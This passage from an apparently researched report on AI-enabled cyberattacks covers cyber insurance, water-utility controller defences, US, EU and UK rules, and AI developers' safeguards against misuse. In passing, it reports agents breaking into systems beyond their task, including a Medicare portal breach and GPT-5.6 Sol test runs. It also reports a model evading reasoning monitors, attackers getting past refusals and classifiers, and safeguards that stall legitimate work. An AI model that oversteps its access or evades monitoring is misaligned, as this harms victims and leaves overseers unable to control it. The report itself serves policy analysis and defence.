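International bodies can coordinate these rules but cannot impose them on banks. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, published a common format for incident reports in April 2025. This could help a bank that has to report one attack to regulators in several countries. Regulators are also worried about attacks that spread across the financial system. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites six unnamed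 sources as saying that banking regulators are increasing their efforts to contain AI risks. The Korea Institute of Finance has warned that AI-powered attacks could grow from a problem for single firms into one for the whole system.

### Cyber insurance

A cyber insurance policy typically helps a firm pay to investigate a breach, restore its systems and deal with claims from customers. Claims Journal reports that insurers are reviewing their policies because it is unclear whether an autonomous AI system counts as an attacker under the usual definitions and who is liable for the losses it causes.

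The South Korean case is fairly easy to classify because a person directed the agent. The case of the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal is harder because nobody intended an attack. A case in which a bank's own AI assistant deleted records while trying to complete a task would be harder still. An insurer might call that a software failure, which the policy may cover on different terms or not at all.

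Attribution can also affect whether an insurer pays. Since March 2023 the Lloyd's of London insurance market has required standalone cyber policies to exclude certain losses from state-backed attacks. A bank and its insurer may therefore argue over whether an attacker was a criminal or a government agent, and AI has weakened some of the clues that investigators use to decide.

AI could cause insurers a larger problem by making many customers suffer losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, expects 10 claims of $1 million each in a year and keeps $20 million in reserve. If one attacker's agents exploit the same flaw at 100 of those firms in a week, the insurer owes $100 million. It could protect itself by charging more, limiting what it pays for a single campaign, or refusing to cover firms that are slow to install patches. Refusing cover might improve security as much as a regulator's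 fine would, at least among firms that buy insurance.

### Newly discovered weaknesses in encryption

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* does not name the affected algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and also saw no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online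 finance, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). No publicly known attack has used the weaknesses, but they are a reason for banks to move to post-quantum standards sooner. The two companies are bringing their own switch forward to the first half of 2027. A bank first has to find every system, payment terminal and supplier connection that uses older encryption, and the asset lists South Korea has proposed would also help with this. Switching will not protect data that an eavesdropper has already recorded if someone later learns how to decrypt it.

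## How are infrastructure operators and governments responding?

US agencies have told operators to take industrial controllers off the public internet, a step that would probably have prevented most of the attacks in the United States described earlier. Many water utilities are too small to employ anyone who could do this. After the summer's attacks, the federal government offered advice and a free pilot programme, but by early December 2026 it did not appear to have adopted any new binding security rules for water systems.

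### What the August advisory recommends

The first of seven steps in the August advisory on Siemens controllers is to inventory every controller and find out which ones an outsider could reach. Greig cites Brian Proctor as saying that most owners of exposed controllers don't know about the exposure because a supplier created it. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA therefore ask owners to send the advisory to their contractors. Two days after the advisory, CISA published a guide to help owners find their exposed equipment, Paganini reports.

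The most important step is to block direct access to controllers from the internet. The attackers found their targets by searching for exposed devices, so blocking access makes a controller much harder to find and stops strangers from sending it commands directly.

Staff still need to reach pumps and tanks at distant sites. SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA* reports that the agency's answer is to send all remote access through a secure gateway, a firewall or a VPN (an encrypted connection for authorised users). An engineer logs in to the gateway with a password and a second check before reaching the controller. Many old controllers can't run a second check, so the operator has to put one in front of them.

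The agencies also recommend setting passwords on the controllers and limiting which computers can program them. The Virginia Department of Health's *Cybersecurity Awareness Month* page adds that operators should keep controllers in "run mode", which prevents remote changes to their programs. Many models set this mode with a physical switch, so an intruder cannot turn it remotely. An intruder may still be able to change a set point in run mode.

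Monitoring can catch an intruder who gets past these barriers. The agencies suggest looking for commands sent at odd hours and for changes with no matching work order. These signs are useful against AI-written software because they don't depend on recognising the code. Operators should also compare what is on each controller with a trusted "gold copy". This comparison could have revealed the altered programs that the Iranian-affiliated group loaded onto American controllers.

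A trusted backup also speeds up recovery. In Braham, Minnesota, workers isolated the affected system, restored a backup and had the plant running again in about 90 minutes, according to *America's Water Systems Are Under Attack. We Are Not Ready* (Noyes, 2026).

The advisory tells operators to follow separate joint guidance that recommends practising running equipment by hand, which is not one of the advisory's own seven steps. Manual operation can keep water flowing after every other protection has failed, but it takes a lot of staff, and a town with one water operator could not keep it up for long. A utility with 12 pumping stations, each needing a half-hour visit every four hours, would have six hours of work to cover in every four. It would need two people on duty at all times, or six a day in eight-hour shifts.

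### Why operators can't patch like banks

The advisory tells operators to install critical patches as soon as possible, but also to test every update before using it on live equipment. A bank can usually restart a web server at night, but restarting a controller may stop a pump or a chemical feed, so the operator often has to wait for a planned shutdown. If a plant shuts down once a year, a patch released at a random time will be installed six months later on average. Attackers now start exploiting serious flaws within days, so the equipment may be exposed for most of that time.

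Large plants can patch sooner by installing a second controller that takes over during an update. They may also have a spare for testing the patch, but a small utility may have neither.

Old equipment makes the problem worse. The Siemens S7-300, one of the series in the advisory, dates from the mid-1990s. Contractor's *Wave of Cyberattacks Targets Nation's Water Infrastructure* notes that some water systems date from the 1940s and 1950s and are highly reliable but lack security features. Utilities have little reason to replace a pump and its controls while they still work. Axios' *Cyberattacks expose U.S. water vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that security also competes for money with ageing pipes and treatment equipment.

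Some weaknesses have no patch. Many older controllers accept commands without checking who sent them, because their designers assumed only trusted machines would be on the network. Tenable's *Frequently asked questions about the active threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* points out that no single patch can end the threat to these controllers, because it does not come from a single flaw. Patching still matters, but for this equipment it is usually less urgent than blocking access from the internet.

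### How exposed are American utilities?

The United States has close to 170,000 water and wastewater systems, according to GAO, the congressional watchdog. Aspen Institute's *Cybersecurity on Tap* reports that more than 97 percent of public water systems serve small or rural populations. In one survey of full-time water operators, 52 percent planned to retire within ten years. They would take with them much of the knowledge needed to run old equipment by hand.

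No US agency seems to have published a national count of exposed controllers. The available figures measure other things:

- By 30 July the FBI had received incident reports from 27 water providers, as Coker (2026), in *White House Launches Pilot Program in Texas to Protect Water Infrastructure*, reports. CISA's later count of more than 100 systems covered everything attackers had targeted that month.
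- EPA told Axios that it had identified vulnerabilities at 277 water systems in 2025. This number depends heavily on how many systems the agency examined.
- Legis1 cites two more figures from Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026). More than 70 percent of the systems that EPA had inspected since September 2023 violated basic requirements for assessing their cyber risks, and 97 systems serving about 26.6 million people had critical or high-risk vulnerabilities.

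EPA's inspector general checked 1,062 larger water systems from the outside and reported in November 2024 that 97 of them, about 9 percent, had serious flaws. Legis1 presents those 97 systems as something the July attacks exposed, but the figure predates the attacks. The 70 percent figure is also from 2024 and concerns missing or incomplete assessments and emergency plans, so it does not show that 70 percent of utilities were easy to hack.

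### Rules or help?

A 2018 law requires water utilities serving more than 3,300 people to assess their physical and cyber risks, according to FDD (2026), a Washington research institute. About 45,000 American systems, including Braham's, are too small for the requirement to apply. Larger utilities must also prepare an emergency plan, but the law does not set a general security standard for them.

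EPA tried to go further in 2023 with a memo telling states to examine cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, arguing that EPA had exceeded its powers and was imposing costs on states and small towns. Water industry associations joined the case, a court suspended the memo, and EPA withdrew it that October. According to GAO, EPA has since identified significant limits on its authority. Stronger federal rules would therefore probably need a new law.

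Senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar proposed the Water Cyber Shield Act in August 2026. The bill would direct EPA to set security standards, assess utilities and require them to correct serious vulnerabilities. It would also make large wastewater systems assess their risks, and extend federal incident reporting to state and local systems that are currently exempt. Route Fifty's *States, feds scramble to prevent more water cyberattacks* (2026) reports that smaller systems would get more flexibility and priority for federal money.

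Route Fifty puts the bill's cost at $300 million a year, while an October opinion article puts it at $600 million, probably because the bill would add $300 million to each of two existing funds. Spread evenly over 170,000 systems, $600 million would be about $3,500 each, far too little to hire a specialist. The money could do much more if it went to the most exposed utilities or paid for staff shared by many utilities.

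Water utilities want federal money and a role in writing the rules. In a letter to Congress after the attacks, the American Water Works Association asked for strong support and described utilities as "historically under-resourced," according to its published summary of the letter (AWWA, 2026). FDD reports that the industry objects to one-size-fits-all rules from EPA and prefers a Water Risk and Resilience Organization, in which people from the industry would draft standards under EPA's oversight. The US electricity industry already has a similar arrangement.

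The National Association of Water Companies, which represents private companies, also supports this body. It says the lack of uniform standards leaves many systems vulnerable, and NAWC (2026) reports that more than 90 percent of its members have comprehensive security plans. Its members would therefore find new standards easier to meet than many small towns. They also have a commercial interest in such standards, since some private companies grow by buying municipal systems, and a town that cannot afford to comply may sell.

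In the opinion article *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems*, security policy specialists Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky (2026) argue that the bill and other recent efforts do not address the underlying causes of the problem. They propose a five-part federal plan that combines stronger defences for large utilities, hands-on help for small ones and federal support for both. One of their reasons is that about 450 large and 4,500 medium-sized systems serve most of the population but have not adopted the advanced protections used in aviation or nuclear power. They also write that about 80 percent of US water systems lack basic security, but this figure needs caution because their source is a senator's press release.

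Manny Teodoro, who studies water utilities, doubts that federal money and agencies can solve the problem, which he blames on fragmented local governance (Teodoro, 2026). He writes that federal money "can’t secure a utility with one operator" and no security staff, while large utilities have more expertise and more customers to share the cost. His argument supports having fewer, larger utilities, but merging thousands of local systems would take years, and many towns would resist losing control of their water.

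Kramer and his co-authors have the better answer for the near term, because the two groups of utilities need different things. A city utility that can afford specialists has little excuse for leaving a controller open to the internet, and a binding standard would give its managers a reason to act. A village utility without a security team would still not have one after being fined. Congress could also start with a narrow rule that no controller may be directly reachable from the internet. Officials could check much of this remotely, although the smallest utilities would still need help complying.

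The Schiff–Klobuchar bill was still a proposal in early October. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Hands-on help and AI tools

Small utilities get some practical help. The National Rural Water Association has sent travelling advisers ("circuit riders") to small systems since 1980. Aspen Digital reports that the association added cybersecurity resources in November 2024, with pilots in Oregon and Vermont. In August 2026 the association and DEF CON Franklin, a volunteer programme, announced a Water Watch Center to help utilities serving fewer than 10,000 people. An adviser who knows a town's equipment can be more useful than another written warning, especially where the only operator has no time to read warnings.

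EPA has also announced $11.75 million in grants for ten projects to protect drinking water from cyberattacks and extreme weather. The money is for midsize and large systems, so it will not reach small ones like Braham's.

The main government programme offering AI tools to operators is Project Watershed 250, which the White House launched in Texas on 31 August. It gives water utilities free security services for six months. *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems* (Sabin, 2026) lists 13 participating companies, including Microsoft, Google and Dragos. According to CyberScoop, the services include authorised test attacks, better protection of existing systems and AI tools for the utilities' own defenders. The White House had been planning the programme for months before the July attacks.

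The pilot should run until about the end of February 2027. The White House says its lessons will inform any expansion to other states, so it is important to publish how many exposed controllers the pilot finds and how many the utilities have secured by the end. The number of utilities that received a tool would be weak evidence of whether they became safer. The participating companies have a commercial interest, because some utilities may become paying customers when the free period ends.

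An AI tool can examine records or explain a warning to someone without security training, but somebody still has to visit the pump and change the equipment. A lack of people will therefore probably limit what AI can do for the smallest utilities. In testimony in May, Nicole Tisdale recommended that Congress fund both AI tools for small utilities and a circuit-rider programme for rural water security, which makes more sense than funding software alone.

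Manufacturers may be able to help more utilities at once by finding flaws in the controllers they sell. However, Corman (2026) told Congress that no industrial control companies were in Project Glasswing, the programme that gave selected organisations early access to Anthropic's Mythos model for defence. Even if manufacturers find more flaws, utilities will still be slow to install the patches.

### Duties in the EU and Britain

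European operators already have broader duties than American water utilities. The EU's NIS2 directive requires water and energy operators to assess their risks and take security measures. They must send a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. The most important operators can be fined up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

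NIS2 generally applies to organisations with at least 50 employees or more than €10 million in turnover, so it leaves out many small utilities, as US rules do. Countries had to write it into national law by October 2024, but many were late. Poland had not finished when attackers struck its wind farms and heating plants in December 2025, so those attacks provide little evidence of how well the new duties work.

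Britain's 2018 rules require large operators to manage their cyber risks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to £17 million. For drinking water, the rules cover suppliers serving at least 200,000 people, compared with 3,300 in America. The higher threshold excludes few homes in England and Wales, because fewer than 20 regional companies supply almost all of them. The British government introduced a bill in November 2025 to shorten the deadline for a first report to 24 hours and raise the maximum fine.

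From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is also due to require manufacturers to give new digital products secure default settings and to provide security updates for a set period. This could help operators without security staff, but the protections will take decades to reach every site if operators keep their existing controllers.

### Which protections would have stopped the attacks?

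| Attack | How far the attacker got, and how | Most useful protection |
|---|---|---|
| US water systems, July 2026 | Took control of controllers that were open to the internet | A secure gateway in front of each controller |
| Siemens controllers, 2026 | Entered exposed controllers with default passwords or minimal protection | A secure gateway and strong passwords |
| Iranian-affiliated group, 2026 | Altered controllers' programs | A secure gateway, run mode and comparison with a trusted copy |
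| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Used default passwords to reach remote-control units | Unique passwords and a second login check |
| Smaller Polish heating plant, 2025 | Entered through a private mobile network where any device could reach any other | Blocking connections between devices that don't need them |
| Monterrey water utility, 2026 | Entered the office network with AI, then failed to guess the password to an industrial platform | A second login check, in case a later guess succeeds |

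Investigators have reported AI use against the equipment or operator in only two of the six cases, Siemens and Monterrey, but the same protections apply to all of them. Dan Moore of the software company FusionAuth told Route Fifty that people had heard the recommended defences "over and over again", and that attackers could exploit weaknesses operators should have fixed long ago. He is right about these cases, where better passwords and fewer open connections would probably have helped more than faster patching.

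AI makes it riskier to delay these measures, because obscure equipment offers less protection when attackers can use a model to interpret the manual. If an operator searches for exposed devices only once a year, a modem that a contractor installs a week after the search could go unnoticed for almost a year, which gives attackers plenty of time to find it.

Operators also need to patch gateways such as firewalls and VPNs within days. Attackers often target flaws in these devices because they face the internet and lead to valuable networks. An operator can usually patch a gateway without stopping a pump, so gateways are much easier to patch than the controllers behind them. But a utility with no technical staff will need a contractor or a shared service to install the patch.

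## What are AI developers doing to prevent misuse?

By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were training their models to refuse most requests for help with hacking, closing accounts that attackers used, and limiting access to their models' strongest hacking abilities to vetted customers. Attackers have got past some of these safeguards. They can also avoid them by using another company's model or running one themselves.

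### Refusals and filters

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests by rewarding refusals. This is hard for hacking, because a criminal and a bank's security team may ask for the same thing, such as proof that a flaw is exploitable. Developers therefore add classifiers, separate programs that check requests and replies and can block an answer the model would otherwise give.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives figures that help separate the effect of classifiers from the effect of the model's own refusals. OpenAI gave its models requests for advanced security work, such as bypassing a login check. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them with all its safeguards on. Approved defenders get the same model without the classifiers, but it completed only 2 percent because it refused the rest. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less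 often, completed 95 percent.

Training works less well against people who try to trick the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that on a set of such attempts, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. Classifiers may catch some of the attempts the models don't refuse, but OpenAI can only test the tricks it knows about.

Anthropic sometimes has a weaker model answer a risky question instead of refusing it. When it released Fable 5 to the public in June, it routed certain high-risk questions to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports. An honest programmer whose question looks suspicious may therefore still get some help. Some security experts warned that Fable's protections might not be enough, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM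 Available to All, Anthropic Announces*.

Stricter safeguards also interrupt more legitimate work. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that its checks could slow or stop tasks with no obvious connection to security.

### Monitoring, bans and warnings

A request can look harmless alone but suspicious as part of a series. Someone might ask on Monday how a company's firewall works and on Friday how to erase its records. OpenAI takes more of this context into account when it monitors users it considers high-risk, and Astra refuses a wider range of their requests.

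When developers find an attacker, they usually close the account. But the attacker may already have done damage, and can often open another account, use a stolen one or switch models. When Anthropic blocked CyberCartel, the group's system already included models from xAI and Moonshot.

Developers often can't tell what an attacker did with a model's answers. In one case, OpenAI saw users working on malware and drafting phishing emails in Korean. It thought the people behind a related set of attacks, described by the security company Trellix, might have been using its models, but it found no evidence that the models had produced the malware in those attacks.

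Developers also have to monitor for agents that attack without being asked. OpenAI tested whether a model would break into the surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. However, OpenAI monitors models partly by reading their written reasoning. Its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra could sometimes evade this monitoring when testers told it to, so better behaviour in tests is only partly reassuring.

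Developers can also warn victims and governments, as Anthropic did during the 2025 espionage campaign. A warning helps only if the developer knows who the victim is and the message reaches someone who can act on it. OpenAI sent an email about the Medicare breach 83 days after it happened, to an inbox for tips from the public.

### Giving defenders the first chance

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it limited access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the aim was to find and fix flaws before similar models spread to people who would misuse them. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

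In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, including power, water and healthcare companies, to Project Glasswing, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). CyberScoop reported at the time that Anthropic would not release models of this class to the public because it lacked sufficient safeguards. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 with new protections.

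Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that this was still true of version 5.2 in November. They differ in their safeguards, so someone who got past all of Fable's would have much of what Anthropic reserves for vetted customers.

OpenAI also released its strongest model in stages. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, which was still in development (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. A model is Critical under the company's rules if it can do either of these things:

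- find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, and write working exploits for them, without human help
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal

OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later. It gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating in November. The Critical level requires stronger safeguards but doesn't prevent a release, and OpenAI itself decides whether the safeguards are strong enough. AISI's tests on a hardened network support the rating, but AISI ran them with the safeguards off, so they don't show whether the safeguards work.

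Both companies now offer their more powerful security tools in tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing and writing exploits |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
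| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work with general models |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations and individuals | Authorised vulnerability research and testing with specialised models |

In November OpenAI added a new model for approved users, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* (2026) describes as better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires individuals to provide a government photo ID and may require a live selfie. Organisations give their registration number, and penetration-testing firms must show evidence of their work or qualifications. Anthropic prohibits extortion, physical damage and the mass destruction of data in every tier. It also requires customers to let it keep their data for monitoring, with some exemptions.

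Checking someone's identity doesn't reveal their intentions, and verified accounts are more valuable to thieves than ordinary ones. OpenAI has therefore required individuals in its programme to use hardware security keys since September. Anthropic is due to require phishing-resistant logins in all three tiers from 15 December. But for some of its requirements, Anthropic only asks organisations to attest that they comply, so it might approve a careless one.

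A safer option is to give customers only the finished result. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that misuse is most likely when someone can instruct the model directly. Its Claude Security product uses Mythos to scan a customer's code, then returns a list of flaws and suggested fixes. The customer can't ask Mythos to write an exploit. The list could still help an attacker if the code belongs to a widely used open-source program, so Anthropic has to be careful about who can use the scanner.

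Less is public about the other large American developers. Google restricts the most cyber-capable version of Gemini 3.8 Flash to a separate tier, according to Futurum's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. Google also disabled the resources linked to PromptSpy, the Android malware that used one of its models. xAI's Grok models appeared in both the South Korean and CyberCartel cases, but the company does not seem to have published a comparable access programme for security work.

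### Removing hacking from the training data

The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, to make the model worse at hacking. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent, still well above the previous model's 33 percent.

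The filtered model failed 19 percent of the test instead of 9.5 percent, but it kept about five sixths of the improvement over its predecessor. This suggests that most of the improvement came from general skills such as programming and working through long tasks, which fits AISI's view that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of such skills. Moonshot may also have missed some of the material it meant to filter out, since ordinary programming guides explain many of the mistakes that attackers exploit. One test of one model can't distinguish between these explanations.

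Filtering training data may work better for subjects that depend on specialised facts than for cyberattacks. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed material relevant to biological weapons from the training data of small models. The models still lacked this knowledge after considerable further training on the subject. By contrast, a model that can read and write code well can work out some attacks from the code itself.

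Even a small effect could be useful in an open-weight model such as Kimi, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November, because filtering is one of the few protections that remain after people download the model. Someone with enough skill and computing power could train the model on the material that was filtered out, but many attackers won't have either. Filtering also affects defenders, because it makes the model worse at hacking for everyone who uses it.

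### What no single developer can control

The South Korean attacker combined products from five developers, so if one had closed the attacker's account, the attacker could have switched to another developer's product. Closing accounts also doesn't stop people who run open-weight models on private machines, because they don't need an account.

Resellers create a similar problem for models that run on a company's servers. Bot Mutiny reports that the attacker probably reached DeepSeek's model through one. A developer can require resellers to check their customers, or cut off those that don't. But cutting off a reseller also affects its legitimate customers, and the attacker can look for a less careful reseller. DeepSeek has also published the weights of many of its models, so a company can offer those models without buying access from DeepSeek.

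The developer of ARTEX, the harness used in South Korea, tried to withdraw it on 8 October by ending public releases, updates and support. The Straits Times reports that the developer also opposed illegal use and denied responsibility for it. The project's page then disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub. Park thought the decision was unlikely to prevent further attacks, because people still had their copies.

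By 21 October there were at least 50 copies and modified versions of the Chinese AI hacking tool, five of them in Korean, according to 최 (2026), in *[단독] 원본 막아도 복제·변종 50개 확산…中 AI 해킹도구 '아르텍스' 한국어판까지 등장*. Others were in Japanese, Russian and French, and people could find some through an ordinary search engine. The security company AhnLab found that some operators had added tools for attacking websites or gaining administrator rights. It is unclear how many of the 50 existed before the original disappeared.

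The number of copies doesn't show how many attackers there are, because some people made modified versions for legitimate security research. 최 reports no confirmed successful attack using one of these versions. Legitimate uses would also make such tools difficult to ban. A small company can use a free penetration-testing tool to find its own weaknesses, but it might not test at all if it had to prove its identity and pay for access.

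### Does restricting access hurt defenders?

The main argument for restriction is that it gives defenders time. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows (Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026)). If every criminal could do this, unpatched systems would be exposed to attack almost as soon as a patch came out.

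The disadvantage is that some defenders also have to wait. In April, Financial News (2026) reported that no South Korean company was in Project Glasswing and described fears that uninvited countries would fall behind. JPMorganChase had access from the start, while the Korean banks that attackers breached that autumn did not have it in April. Access probably would not have protected Shinhan, though. The bank had checked for this type of weakness two years earlier, so its problem was probably not a lack of tools for finding flaws.

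Foreign institutions also depend on decisions by the US government. Export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time, and Anthropic then restored it to a set of US organisations with the government's approval. Anthropic and US officials together review every application for the company's highest tier. A foreign bank may therefore need US government approval to use the best model for testing its own interbank transfer system.

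Axios also points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. The AI companies have a commercial interest in these decisions because they sell security products themselves. Large security companies also benefit. CrowdStrike was one of Anthropic's first partners, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) lists it among the companies that can build OpenAI's models into their products. A start-up without the same access may struggle to compete.

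Access had become easier by October. Individuals with a paid Claude plan can apply for Anthropic's lowest security tier, and the company aims to decide within two days. It aims to decide on applications for penetration testing within two weeks, but high demand was causing delays. A savings bank with six security staff may have more trouble finding someone to use the tool than getting approval. A finished product, such as a scanner that suggests fixes, would probably help such a bank more than direct access to a model.

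Many defenders can also do useful work without a restricted model. According to CyberScoop, customers used Claude Security to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks when it still ran on the publicly available Opus 4.8. Ari Herbert-Voss, who runs the security start-up RunSybil, argues that a combination of open-source models can find flaws about as well as Mythos, Digital Today reports. If he is right, restricting access to such models hinders both defenders and attackers less than critics and supporters of the restrictions expect.

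Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says that checking, disclosing and patching flaws now takes longer than finding them. The volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software may receive more reports than they can handle. Anthropic has offered $35 million in credits for work on open-source security. The credits can pay for a model to suggest patches, but someone still has to review those patches.

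On balance, there is a strong case for restricting the use of AI models to write exploits, but only a weak one for restricting their use to scan one's own code. The companies have been moving towards this approach by tightening checks on offensive work and making it easier to access tools that only return fixes.

### When developers must report an incident

Two American states have passed laws requiring some AI developers to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires reports within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires them within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The New York law applies to developers of the most advanced models with annual revenue above $500 million, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

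Both laws concern "critical safety incidents", which in California include harm from a catastrophic risk. To count on this ground, a single incident must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. If the incident is a cyberattack, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. New York's definition is similar.

These laws can therefore cover a customer's misuse, but only in an extreme case. The thefts from smaller South Korean firms totalled about $745,000, less than a thousandth of California's threshold, and a person directed the agent in the attacks that CrowdStrike traced. The $1.5 billion theft from Bybit was large enough, but investigators have not attributed it to AI. Google's fully automated case might meet the test for lack of oversight, but nobody has reported losses from it close to the required scale.

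California's law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. That could apply to some agents that escape from test environments, but not to a customer who uses a model that follows instructions to steal from a bank.

Developers can therefore choose not to disclose most criminal misuse, and the public learns about it mainly when they publish. Lawmakers could lower the reporting threshold, for example by requiring a report whenever a developer finds that its model carried out most of a successful intrusion. Regulators would then have figures that don't depend on what each company chooses to publish. But developers can only report misuse they discover, so such a rule would still miss most attacks that use open-weight models on private machines.
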